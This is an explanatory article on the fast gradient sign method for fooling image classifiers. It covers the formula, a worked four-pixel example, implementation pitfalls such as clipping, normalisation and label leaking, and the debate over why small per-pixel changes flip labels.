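# The fast gradient sign method: how it fools image classifiers, and how the attack shows in heatmaps and early-layer activations

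## Image classifiers, input gradients and adversarial examples

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an image so that a neural network mislabels it, although a person sees the same picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. In their best-known demonstration, GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too faint to notice. The method moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount, and a single calculation determines the direction for each value.

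An adversarial image looks like the original, so researchers compare what happens inside the network when it processes each one. They use heatmaps and activations. Heatmaps, such as saliency maps and Grad-CAM, mark the image regions that contribute to a class score. Activations are the numbers that the network's units output as it computes its answer.

### From pixels to a loss

An image enters a classifier as a list of numbers. A 28×28 greyscale image of a handwritten digit has one value per pixel, so its list has 784 entries. A colour photograph has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so at 224×224 pixels its list has 150,528 entries. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most software rescales the values to between 0 and 1 before passing them to the network. When people say that FGSM changes "every pixel", they mean every entry in this list,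 so the red, green and blue values of one pixel can move in different directions.

Three public collections of labelled images turn up again and again in this work:

- MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, describe, holds 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28×28 and grey.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes such as frog, truck and airplane, and Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, sets aside 10,000 of them for testing.
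- ImageNet is far larger, and its usual 1,000-class version has over a million training photographs and 50,000 validation images, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024).

The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, using a separate set of weights for each class. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a four-pixel image whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, plus a constant of 1.1, which gives a cat score of −96.8. The weights for "dog" give 437.9, so this classifier scores dog above cat. These raw scores are called logits. A deep network does much more arithmetic to compute its logits, but it also produces one per class, and the largest determines the label.

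Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: raise *e* to the power of each logit, then divide each result by the sum of them all. In symbols, with $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

*Neural Networks and Backpropagation* (Krishna and Pratt, 2026) uses the example of a cat image for which the classifier gives cat a logit of 3.2 and two other classes 5.1 and −1.7. The exponentials of these logits are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and almost 0. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits would not change them.

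Training needs a single number for how wrong the classifier is on an image. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the true class. For the cat above, the loss is −log(0.13), or 2.04. It would be zero if the classifier gave the cat a probability of 1, and it has no upper limit. Krishna and Pratt note that a network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of about 2.3.

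An attack that works by raising the loss can succeed in raising it without changing the predicted label. If the probability of the true class falls from 0.99 to 0.60, for example, the loss rises about fiftyfold, from 0.01 to 0.51, but the label stays the same. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that raising the loss, as FGSM does, is a sensible way to cause a mistake, but that no given increase guarantees one.

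### Filters, feature maps and ReLU

Most research on FGSM and heatmaps concerns convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image, and each filter uses the same weights at every position. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), from a Stanford course, gives the example of a filter of 5×5 pixels and three colour channels on a 32×32 colour image. At each position, the layer multiplies the filter's 75 weights by the 75 values underneath, then adds up the products and a constant to get one number, called an activation. The filter fits in 28 positions across and 28 down, so its activations form a 28×28 grid, or feature map (the course calls it an activation map). Six filters produce six feature maps, and the next layer applies its own filters to all six together.

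A large activation means that the patch under the filter resembles the pattern in the filter's weights. After training, first-layer filters often detect edges at a particular angle or contrasts between two colours. People can view these filters directly as images because their weights have the same red, green and blue channels as the input image. Deeper filters tend to respond to larger structures, such as eyes or letters, and are harder to visualise.

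An activation function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), follows each convolution. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Without this step, the stack of layers would collapse into a single linear classifier, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. ReLU also passes small changes on at full strength while a unit's input stays above zero, and blocks them while it stays below zero.

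Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Li and colleagues date the takeover by transformers, a design that came from language processing, to 2021. Transformers contain a component called "attention", which calculates how much each part of the input should draw on every other part. Writers on heatmaps use the word much more loosely. When they say that an attack "shifts the model's attention" from the dog to the grass, they mean that the heatmap marks different regions as important. From here on, this report uses "attention" only in the loose sense, which also applies to convolutional networks that have no attention component.

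### Two gradients from one calculation

A gradient gives the rate at which a calculation's result changes as each input changes slightly while the others stay fixed. A classifier's loss depends on both the weights and the image's pixels, so it has a gradient with respect to each.

In the four-pixel classifier, the second pixel has the value 231 and its cat weight is −0.5. Raising the pixel by 1 lowers the cat score by 0.5, so the slope of the score with respect to the pixel is the weight. If the weight rises by 0.01 and the pixel stays the same, the score goes up by 2.31, so the slope with respect to the weight is the pixel value. Both slopes are harder to work out in a deep network, but they are still separate quantities with separate uses.

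Training repeatedly makes small changes to a network's weights, using the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights to lower the loss across the training set. An attack like FGSM leaves the weights fixed and changes the image instead. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, called the input gradient, to move the image in a direction that raises the loss. The network still gives its original answer for the original image.

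One could estimate the input gradient by changing one pixel value slightly, running the network again, recording the change in the loss, and repeating this for each value. Krishna and Pratt demonstrate the same method on weights rather than pixels. In their example, adding 0.0001 to a weight lowers the loss from 1.25347 to 1.25322, a slope of −2.5. For a 224×224 colour photograph, this method would take 150,528 extra runs of the network and still give only an approximate gradient.

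Backpropagation computes the input gradient exactly, in about the time of a few runs of the network. It starts from the loss and works backwards through the layers using the chain rule of calculus. According to course slides from Georgia Tech, each layer takes the gradient of the loss with respect to its output and computes the gradients with respect to its own weights and its own input. The gradient with respect to its input is then passed to the layer before it. The first layer's input is the image, so computing the input gradient adds one step to a calculation that training already performs, and the usual software libraries can return it on request.

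The input gradient has the same shape as the image, with one slope for every pixel value, so it can be used both to attack a classifier and to draw a heatmap. FGSM uses the signs of the loss gradient to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel value. Some of the heatmaps that people use to study the attack instead show the size of a class logit's gradient at each pixel, which can be compared with the photograph.

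### What counts as an adversarial example

Wiyatno and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input designed to make a model err, although it resembles a valid input to a human. The perturbation, η, is the difference between the attacked image $x'$ and the original $x$. The usual formal definition requires η to be smaller than some limit and the predicted label to change. An implicit assumption is that the classifier labels the original image correctly. Because changing a wrong label might correct it, a careful test starts from images that the network classifies correctly.

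"Smaller than some limit" calls for a way to measure size. FGSM uses the max norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value:

$$\|\eta\|_\infty = \max_i |\eta_i|.$$

Epsilon (ε) limits the max norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Other attacks limit the Euclidean distance or the number of pixels changed, and these measures can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. For a 28×28 digit image with values from 0 to 1, changing all 784 values by 0.1 gives a max norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean length of 2.8. Turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 on both measures. The single-pixel change is therefore ten times as large by max norm but only about a third as large by Euclidean length.

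Goodfellow and colleagues chose the max norm because an image with 8 bits per value cannot record differences finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to a perturbation that stays below that precision at every pixel. This argument holds for tiny perturbations but not for the larger values of ε that many experiments use. For those, the max norm is a convenient rule that only roughly approximates what people notice.

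Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model, including its weights, and can compute its input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, so backpropagation through the target is impossible. The attacker can get around this with a transfer attack, which involves computing the perturbation on another model, perhaps one trained for the purpose, and submitting the resulting image to the target. This often works, though there is no obvious reason why it should.

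### The discovery of 2013

Attacks on machine learning are older than deep learning. By 2013, spammers had been defeating learned spam filters with well-chosen words for about a decade, and researchers had used gradients to attack simpler classifiers. Surprisingly, image networks that performed excellently on ordinary tests were also vulnerable. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that changes people could hardly see could make these networks misclassify images, and they named the altered images "adversarial examples".

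Their method picks a wrong label $l$ and searches for the nearest image that gets it. Solving that directly is hard, so they solved an easier problem, which Carlini and Wagner restate in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016):

$$\text{minimise}\quad c\,\|x - x'\|_2^2 + \text{loss}_l(x') \quad\text{with every value of } x' \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

The first term keeps the new image close to the old one, and the second falls as the network grows more confident in the wrong label. The constant $c$ sets the balance between them. If $c$ is too large, the image barely changes and keeps its label, but if it is too small, the label flips with a larger change than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues therefore tried different values of $c$, running L-BFGS for each. L-BFGS is a general optimisation routine that takes many steps and needs new gradients as it goes.

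Sensitivity to noise alone could not explain these results. When Szegedy and colleagues added enough random noise to MNIST digits to make them hard to read, the network still classified 51% of them correctly. It classified none of the adversarial examples correctly, though a person could read them easily. Many of the examples also fooled networks with a different design, or networks trained on none of the same images. This transfer between networks is the more troubling finding, because a quirk of one network's weights should not carry over to a network with different weights.

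Szegedy and colleagues tried to make networks less vulnerable to adversarial examples by mixing such examples into the training set, and saw some benefit. But each training update changes the network's weights, so the old examples become outdated and training needs new ones. If the search took 50 gradient calculations per image (a made-up but modest figure), one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training digits would need three million of them just to generate the adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues gave this amount of computation as the reason such training had not been practical. Their fast method needs only one gradient calculation per image. It computes the input gradient, keeps only its signs, multiplies them by ε and adds the result to the image.

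FGSM is faster because it no longer searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The attacker chooses ε in advance, and the method changes every pixel value with a nonzero gradient by that full amount, even when a smaller change would flip the label.

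## Computing the perturbation with one gradient step

The whole attack fits in one formula:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The loss $J$ depends on the network's weights $\theta$, the image $x$ and the label $y$. The input gradient is $\nabla_x J$, and the sign function turns its positive entries into +1 and its negative entries into −1, leaving zeros unchanged. Adding $\eta$ to the image gives the attacked image, $x' = x + \eta$. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the formula by treating the loss as a linear function of the pixel values near the original image. Under that assumption, one can calculate the most damaging perturbation without a search.

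### Why every pixel moves by the full epsilon

The attacker wants to raise the loss as far as possible without changing any pixel value by more than ε. In a deep network, the loss depends on the pixels in such a complicated way that solving this problem exactly is impractical. For small changes, however, the input gradient predicts the new loss quite well. Writing $g$ for the gradient,

$$J(\theta, x+\eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\eta_i.$$

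This first-order approximation multiplies each pixel value's slope by its change and adds up the results. The attacker cannot change the first term, so only the sum matters.

The max norm makes the sum easy to maximise because it limits each pixel value separately, so a large change to one value doesn't reduce how far another can move. If one pixel value has a slope of 3, its term in the sum is largest when it moves by +ε. If another has a slope of −0.01, its term is largest when it moves by −ε, which adds 0.01ε to the loss. That gain is tiny, but it doesn't restrict any other value, so the second value should move as far as the first. Applying the same reasoning to every entry in the list gives ε·sign(*g*). The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the slopes' sizes, $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$, which is why images with more pixels tend to be easier to attack.

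The accuracy of the approximation depends on ε. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the loss after a signed step falls short of the highest loss within the limit by an amount of order ε². Halving ε therefore cuts the possible shortfall to about a quarter. The proof assumes a smooth loss and guarantees little for large ε, where the slopes at the original image may no longer describe the loss at the attacked one.

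The method is exact at any ε for logistic regression, a two-class classifier built on a single weighted sum of the pixels, because the slopes of its logit are the same for every image. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits attacked with ε = 0.25.

### The Euclidean version keeps the proportions

If the attacker must instead limit the perturbation's Euclidean length, the pixels do share a budget, and it pays to spend more of it where the slope is steep. The best perturbation then points along the gradient itself:

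$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

A pixel value with ten times the slope of another now changes ten times as much. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) derive this version and FGSM from one general formula in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*. They also consider a limit on the sum of all the changes. Under that limit, the whole allowed change goes to the pixel value with the steepest slope.

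Perturbations that keep the gradient's proportions can contain recognisable shapes. When Lyu and colleagues magnified some of them tenfold on MNIST digits, a 3 gained strokes that made it look more like an 8, and a 2 lost its bottom right corner and resembled a 7. FGSM discards the sizes of the slopes, so it moves a pixel in an empty patch of sky by the same ε as one on the panda's face. An FGSM perturbation therefore cannot show which regions most affect the classifier's output.

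*Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) counts the lost proportions as a flaw. It measures the damage by the angle between the signed step and the true gradient, whose cosine is

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{n}\,\|g\|_2},$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the slopes' sizes and $n$ is the number of nonzero slopes. The angle is zero only when all those slopes have the same size. The paper's argument concerns attacks that repeat the step many times, however. For a single step under a max-norm limit, the derivation above still favours the sign.

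### The procedure in order

In code, the attack takes a few lines. This version assumes an image with values from 0 to 1 and a function `normalise` that converts them to the scale on which the network trained:

```
set the model to evaluation mode
logits = model(normalise(x))
loss   = cross_entropy(logits, y)
g      = gradient of loss with respect to x
x_adv  = clip(x + epsilon * sign(g), 0, 1)
label  = class with the largest logit in model(normalise(x_adv))
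```

Evaluation mode turns off behaviour used only in training. Dropout layers, for example, set random activations to zero during training. If they stay on, the gradient comes from a network with randomly chosen activations missing, and the same clean image can receive different labels on two runs. The weights stay fixed because the code never updates them, not because of evaluation mode.

Clipping sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1, so the result is still a valid image. A black pixel that the formula would darken therefore stays black. This matters for MNIST, whose images are mostly black background. After clipping, each pixel value changes by at most ε, and many may change by less.

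The final classification is necessary because the formula does not guarantee that the classifier will make a mistake. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) therefore call the output a "candidate adversarial image" in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*.

The attack needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, plus another forward pass to check the result. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a variant without the backward pass. The variant predicts the gradient by applying a linear formula, with coefficients chosen beforehand, to one layer's activations from the forward pass. Even standard FGSM takes little compute and is easy to interpret, and *Evasion Attacks* (2026) still recommends it as a baseline for teaching and benchmarks.

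### A four-pixel example

The attack can be computed by hand for a classifier with four input pixels, two classes (0 and 1) and a single logit $z$. A positive logit means class 1. The probability of class 1 is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, the same as softmax gives for two classes with logits $z$ and 0. The weights are (0.5, −1, 1.5, −0.5) with no bias term, the image is (0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4), and its true class is 1.

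On the clean image the logit is

$$0.5(0.6) - 1(0.3) + 1.5(0.5) - 0.5(0.4) = 0.55,$$

so the probability of class 1 is 0.634. The label is correct, and the loss is −log(0.634), or 0.455.

Backpropagation starts from the loss. Its slope with respect to the logit is the probability minus 1, which is −0.366, so the loss falls as the logit rises. The slope of the logit with respect to each pixel is that pixel's weight. Multiplying the two gives the input gradient, and the rest follows with ε = 0.2:

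| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Weight | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Loss gradient | −0.183 | 0.366 | −0.549 | 0.183 |
| Sign | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Perturbation | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Attacked value | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

All four attacked values lie between 0 and 1, so clipping changes nothing. The new logit is

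$$0.5(0.4) - 1(0.5) + 1.5(0.3) - 0.5(0.6) = -0.15.$$

The probability of class 1 drops to 0.463 and the label flips to 0. The changes to the four pixels lower the logit by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, a total of 0.7. Since the logit starts at 0.55 and falls by 3.5 for each unit of ε, the label flips once ε passes 0.157. An attack with ε = 0.15 would have raised the loss without changing the label.

In this example, the first-order formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.256, but it rises by 0.315, from 0.455 to 0.771. The formula underestimates the rise because the cross-entropy loss curves upwards as the logit falls, even though the logit itself is exactly linear in the pixels. The choice of signs is still the best one, because lowering the logit always raises the loss.

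Steps along the gradient itself give a useful comparison:

| Perturbation | Largest pixel change | Euclidean length | New logit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed step (FGSM) | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Gradient step of equal Euclidean length | 0.31 | 0.40 | −0.22 | 0 |
| Gradient step with equal largest change | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 1 |

At the same Euclidean length as the sign step, the gradient step lowers the logit further, but it changes the third pixel by 0.31, which exceeds the max-norm limit. Scaling it down to meet the limit changes the other three pixels by less than the limit allows, so it lowers the logit less than the sign step does and no longer flips the label.

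### Which label to use, and in which direction

The formula needs a label $y$, which can be either the true label or the network's prediction for the clean image. The two labels, and therefore the perturbations, differ only when the network misclassifies the clean image. In that case, using the true label can ruin a test.

Kurakin and colleagues discovered this when they trained Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on a mixture of clean images and FGSM images made with the true labels. The trained network scored 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on images attacked with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, so the attack must have changed the network's answer from wrong to right on at least 12 in every 100 images. They call this effect label leaking. Their explanation is that a single step computed from the true label alters the image in a simple, predictable way, and that the network learned to recognise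 the alteration and infer the label from it.

When they trained and tested with single steps that did not use the true label, the attack no longer raised accuracy, which was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% at ε = 8. This supports their explanation. They recommend using the predicted label instead of the true one when testing a network. Leaking is mainly a risk for networks trained on FGSM images, since others have had no chance to learn the pattern. Its size varies a great deal. In the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on attacked digits, it affected at most 79 of the 10,000 test images.

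The official PyTorch tutorial, *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), uses the true label but avoids the worst of the problem. Its code skips every image that the network misclassifies before the attack and counts it as an error, so accuracy under attack can never exceed clean accuracy.

The attacks so far are untargeted: any wrong label will do. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong class $t$, and the attacker lowers the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. This reverses the sign in front of ε:

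$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t)\big).$$

With only two classes, as in the four-pixel example, moving towards class 0 gives the same perturbation as moving away from class 1. With many classes, the targeted attack is much harder, as Carlini and Wagner found in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. For each image, they searched for the smallest ε that worked and recorded a failure only if none did. Untargeted FGSM fooled Inception v3 on all the test images. Targeted FGSM succeeded on 2% of images when the target was chosen at random, and on none when the target was the class the network rated least likely. On simpler tasks with ten classes, random targets worked for 42% of MNIST digits and 51% of CIFAR-10 images.

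A targeted step that misses its target class can still make the classifier mislabel the image. Kurakin and colleagues took single steps towards the least likely class on an ordinary Inception v3, and at ε = 8 its accuracy fell from 78.4% to 27.2%. Together with Carlini and Wagner's result, this suggests that most of the images ended up in a third class, neither the correct one nor the target. Evaluations of targeted attacks should therefore count the images that reach the target separately from those that only lose the correct label.

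### Errors that spoil a run

Most mistakes in running FGSM produce no error message. The code finishes, some labels change or fail to change, and the numbers look plausible.

Many implementation errors come from confusion about the pixel scale. The PyTorch tutorial clips to the range from 0 to 1. TensorFlow's *Adversarial example using FGSM* scales pixels to the range from −1 to 1 and clips to that. If someone copies the first clipping rule into the second program, every value darker than mid-grey becomes mid-grey. The label may well change, but the lost shading could be responsible, and the heatmaps and activations would then reflect that loss rather than the attack. This error can be caught by checking that the largest difference between the attacked image and the original does not exceed ε.

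Normalisation causes a similar problem. Many networks expect each pixel value to have the training set's mean subtracted and then be divided by its standard deviation. For MNIST, the mean is 0.1307 and the standard deviation is 0.3081, so black becomes about −0.42 and white about 2.82. Clipping these normalised values to between 0 and 1 would turn a white digit on black into mid-grey on dark grey. Inkawhich therefore undoes the normalisation, adds the perturbation, clips, and normalises again before the second classification. The tutorial takes the gradient with respect to the normalised image but applies it to the original one. This doesn't affect FGSM, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the gradient's sign. It would distort the Euclidean version on colour images, where each colour channel has its own standard deviation.

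Normalisation also changes what ε means. UvA DLC Notebooks' *Tutorial 10*, from a course at the University of Amsterdam, attacks ResNet-34, an ImageNet classifier, with ε = 0.02, and the error rate rises from 19.10% to 93.56%. The code adds 0.02 to normalised values, which is a little over 1 step on the 0–255 scale. A reader who assumed the 0–1 scale would think each pixel had moved by 5 steps and would overestimate the network's resistance more than fourfold. The code also doesn't clip the result, so black or white pixels can move outside the range of a real image.

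Saving the attacked image can undo the attack, because image files store pixel values as whole numbers and the attack produces fractions. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) calls the largest resulting change to a pixel the discretisation error. Carlini and Wagner note that it rarely matters for FGSM at ε = 0.1, which is about 25 steps on the 0–255 scale. It matters a great deal at small ε. A perturbation of 0.0015 on the 0–1 scale is about 0.4 of a step, so rounding to the nearest whole number restores the original image exactly.

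The rounding method also affects the saved image. *DMS* (2024) explains that software may round to the nearest whole number, round up or drop the fraction. With ε = 0.007 on the 0–1 scale, a pixel stored as 100 should move to 101.8 or 98.2. Dropping the fraction gives 101 or 98, a change of one step up or two steps down, so the image darkens slightly. Setting ε to a whole number of steps, such as 2/255, avoids this if the original pixel values are also whole numbers, but they may not be after a photograph is resized. The file format must also be lossless, because JPEG compression changes pixel values. The surest test is to reload the saved file, classify it, and use that version for the heatmaps and activations.

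The attack leaves a pixel unchanged if its slope is exactly zero. A very small slope still moves the pixel by the full step, because the sign function gives the same result for 0.000001 as for 10. In the four-pixel classifier, every slope contains the factor "probability minus 1". With a logit of 20, the probability is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic stores it as exactly 1. Code that then subtracts 1 gets a slope of zero for all four pixels, so the attack does nothing.

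This happened on a large scale with defensive distillation, a training method proposed as protection against attacks. Carlini and Wagner found that it made the logits roughly a hundred times larger, so the loss gradient came out as zero for almost every image. FGSM failed, but their own attacks, which use the logits directly, found an adversarial example for every image they tried. Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax should have restored the gradient, but FGSM still failed, and they could not explain why. It is worth counting how many gradient entries are exactly zero before concluding that a network resists FGSM.

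*Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) correctly describes the method in words as a linearisation of the loss, but its printed formula omits the sign function and adds ε times the raw gradient. In the four-pixel example, that formula would change no pixel by more than 0.11 and leave the logit at 0.28, so the label would not flip. On a confident network, where gradients are much smaller, the perturbation could almost vanish.

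The same report warns that a good test result may indicate either a robust network or a weak implementation of the attack, and asks researchers to state the software version and every setting. The warning still applies. In a comparison of 102 attacks summarised in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), one attack on CIFAR-10 scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. The four-pixel classifier is a convenient first test of any FGSM code. With ε = 0.2, the code should return the image (0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6) and a logit of −0.15.

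## Why many tiny pixel changes add up to a wrong label

In the four-pixel example, FGSM had to move each pixel by more than 15% of the brightness range to flip the label. The classifier's label for the panda photograph changed to "gibbon" when each value moved by about one step out of 255. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, such a small change can work because a photograph has so many pixels that their individually negligible effects add up to a large change in a logit. Other researchers dispute parts of this linear explanation, and some have proposed different ones.

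### Adding up the pixels

Take a classifier with a single logit that is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Its slopes are the weights $w_i$, so with $n$ pixel values and weights of average size $m$, the signed step moves the logit towards the wrong class by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n.$$

The max norm limits ε but puts no limit on $n$.

A 28×28 digit image has 784 pixels. Suppose the classifier gives each pixel a weight of size 0.05, and the attack changes each pixel by ε = 0.1. Each change shifts the logit by only 0.005, but together they shift it by 3.92. If the clean logit is 2, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.88. The attack lowers the logit to −1.92 and the probability to 0.13.

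Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography" (steganography is hiding a message inside a picture). The classifier responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even when other patterns in the image are far stronger. A faint pattern laid over a digit can therefore change the weighted sum while a person still sees the digit.

The clearest test of this reasoning is the logistic regression model in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", which classifies handwritten 3s and 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. The attack adds the same pattern of signs, scaled by ε, to every 3 and subtracts it from every 7. A digit is still classified correctly only if its original logit favoured the correct class by more than ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and almost no digits had a margin that large.

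The argument extends to deep networks if we also assume that they behave almost linearly near an image. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers choose components such as ReLU partly because near-linear networks are easier to train. They also plotted a deep network's ten logits for a handwritten 4 as they varied ε. The logits followed a few long, straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. That persistence counts against an older idea that adversarial images sit in tiny, scattered pockets, because the label would then switch back and forth as ε grew.

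"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports an attack on a radial basis function network, which is strongly nonlinear and gives confident answers only near patterns it has stored. The network still mislabelled 55.4% of attacked MNIST digits at ε = 0.25, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was 1.2%. A deep network built from near-linear parts had an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

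### The same change with random signs

If the sign for each pixel is chosen at random, the shifts mostly cancel. In the 784-pixel example, each pixel then shifts the logit by +0.005 or −0.005 with equal chance. The sum of these shifts averages zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is 0.005 × √784, or 0.14. A random perturbation that lowers the logit might therefore take it from 2 to 1.86 and reduce the probability from 0.88 to 0.87. FGSM's shift of 3.92 is 28 times as large, although the two perturbations have the same max norm and Euclidean length.

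The ratio is √*n* when all the weights have the same size, which gives 388 for a 224×224 colour photograph. Unequal weights make it smaller. If they follow a bell curve, the ratio is about 0.8√*n*, or 22 for the digit and 310 for the photograph. For a deep network, the input gradient replaces the weights, and the comparison is only as accurate as the first-order approximation.

FGSM can flip the label even if some of the signs are wrong. If a fraction $f$ of the signs are correct in the 784-pixel example, the logit falls by $3.92(2f-1)$, so the label flips once about 76% are correct. Signs chosen by coin toss would be 50% correct on average, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so they have almost no chance of reaching 76%.

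Any FGSM test can use a random-sign control to separate the effect of the perturbation's size from that of its direction. For each image, the tester adds a perturbation with random signs at the same ε, clips the result in the same way and classifies it. If random signs change almost as many labels as FGSM does, the perturbation's size is responsible and the gradient adds little. If they change almost none, the direction is responsible. The control is also useful for heatmaps and activations, which can change simply because the image is noisier.

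Training on random noise does little to protect a network against FGSM. In most random perturbations, the effects of the pixel changes largely cancel out, so the logits barely move and the network learns little about the harmful direction. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, it still mislabelled 86.2% of FGSM digits, compared with 89.4% for a network without such training. Training on FGSM digits reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

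### The dispute over the number of pixels

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) reject the inference, which the formula εmn seems to support, that larger images are easier to attack. They accept that the attack's shift grows with $n$, but argue that the clean logit grows too if the weights and pixel values stay similarly distributed. In their view, the shift matters only when "considered relatively to the activations themselves", and the ratio of shift to activation stays constant.

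In the running example, doubling the digit's height and width by copying pixels gives the image four times as many pixels. If every weight stays at 0.05, the attack's shift at ε = 0.1 rises from 3.92 to 15.68, but the clean logit also rises, from 2 to 8. The label therefore still flips when ε passes 0.051.

Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200, which gave them about 51 times as many pixels. They trained a linear classifier at each size, and both had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the digits misclassified took a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly, those are changes of 0.164 and 0.155 per pixel, so the extra pixels barely helped the attacker.

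They also built a problem with 10,000 pixels and no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and to give every pixel on the right about the same weight. To change its answer for a white image, an attacker must darken the right half past mid-grey, and by then a person would also see the image as moving towards the other class. Linearity and a large number of pixels are therefore not enough to make a classifier vulnerable.

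A later result supports the linear arithmetic in a narrower form. In *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example*, Godfrey (2023) studied projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient-sign steps within the ε limit, and let it change images only along some directions. Under a max-norm limit, success depended on ε multiplied by the share of directions available, so halving the share had about the same effect as halving ε. A simple linear model predicts the same relationship. This doesn't conflict with Tanay and Griffin's results on enlarged digits, because they varied the size of the image rather than the share of directions open to the attacker.

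### Boundaries that tilt towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's explanation starts from the fact that real images fill only a thin slice of the space of possible pixel values. A classifier's boundary has to separate the classes inside that slice, but outside it the boundary can run in almost any direction without affecting test accuracy, and it may lie very close to the images.

Suppose two quantities describe an image. The first, $u$, is a difference that people can see, and equals 1 in one class and −1 in the other. The second, $v$, is a faint pattern that stays within 0.001 of zero in real images. One classifier labels images by the sign of $u$, and another by the sign of $u + 10v$. They agree on every real image, because $10v$ stays within 0.01 of zero. Starting from an image with $u = 1$, an attacker has to change $u$ by more than 1 to fool the first classifier, but can fool the second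 by changing $v$ by a little more than 0.1, because the second classifier's decision boundary is tilted along $v$.

Even an extreme tilt may barely reduce accuracy. Tanay and Griffin calculate that if the images' variance along the faint direction is a millionth of their variance across it, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels. Their experiments with linear classifiers suggest that overfitting causes the strongest tilts. An overfitted classifier can use faint patterns to fit a few odd training images. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced the tilt.

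The sum εmn gives the attack's shift but leaves out the size of the clean logit. In the example, weight on a faint pattern increases the shift but adds almost nothing to the clean logit. A classifier is vulnerable when the total size of its weights is large compared with the logits that real images produce, regardless of the number of pixels.

Tanay and Griffin also question how far the experiment on 3s and 7s applies to deep networks. Its perturbation is plainly visible at ε = 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues see no connection between it and the digits, but Tanay and Griffin think it resembles the average 3 minus the average 7. A perturbation for GoogLeNet is far fainter and looks like noise. So the linear explanation is exact for the 3s-and-7s model, but the problem there is weaker and less puzzling than in deep networks.

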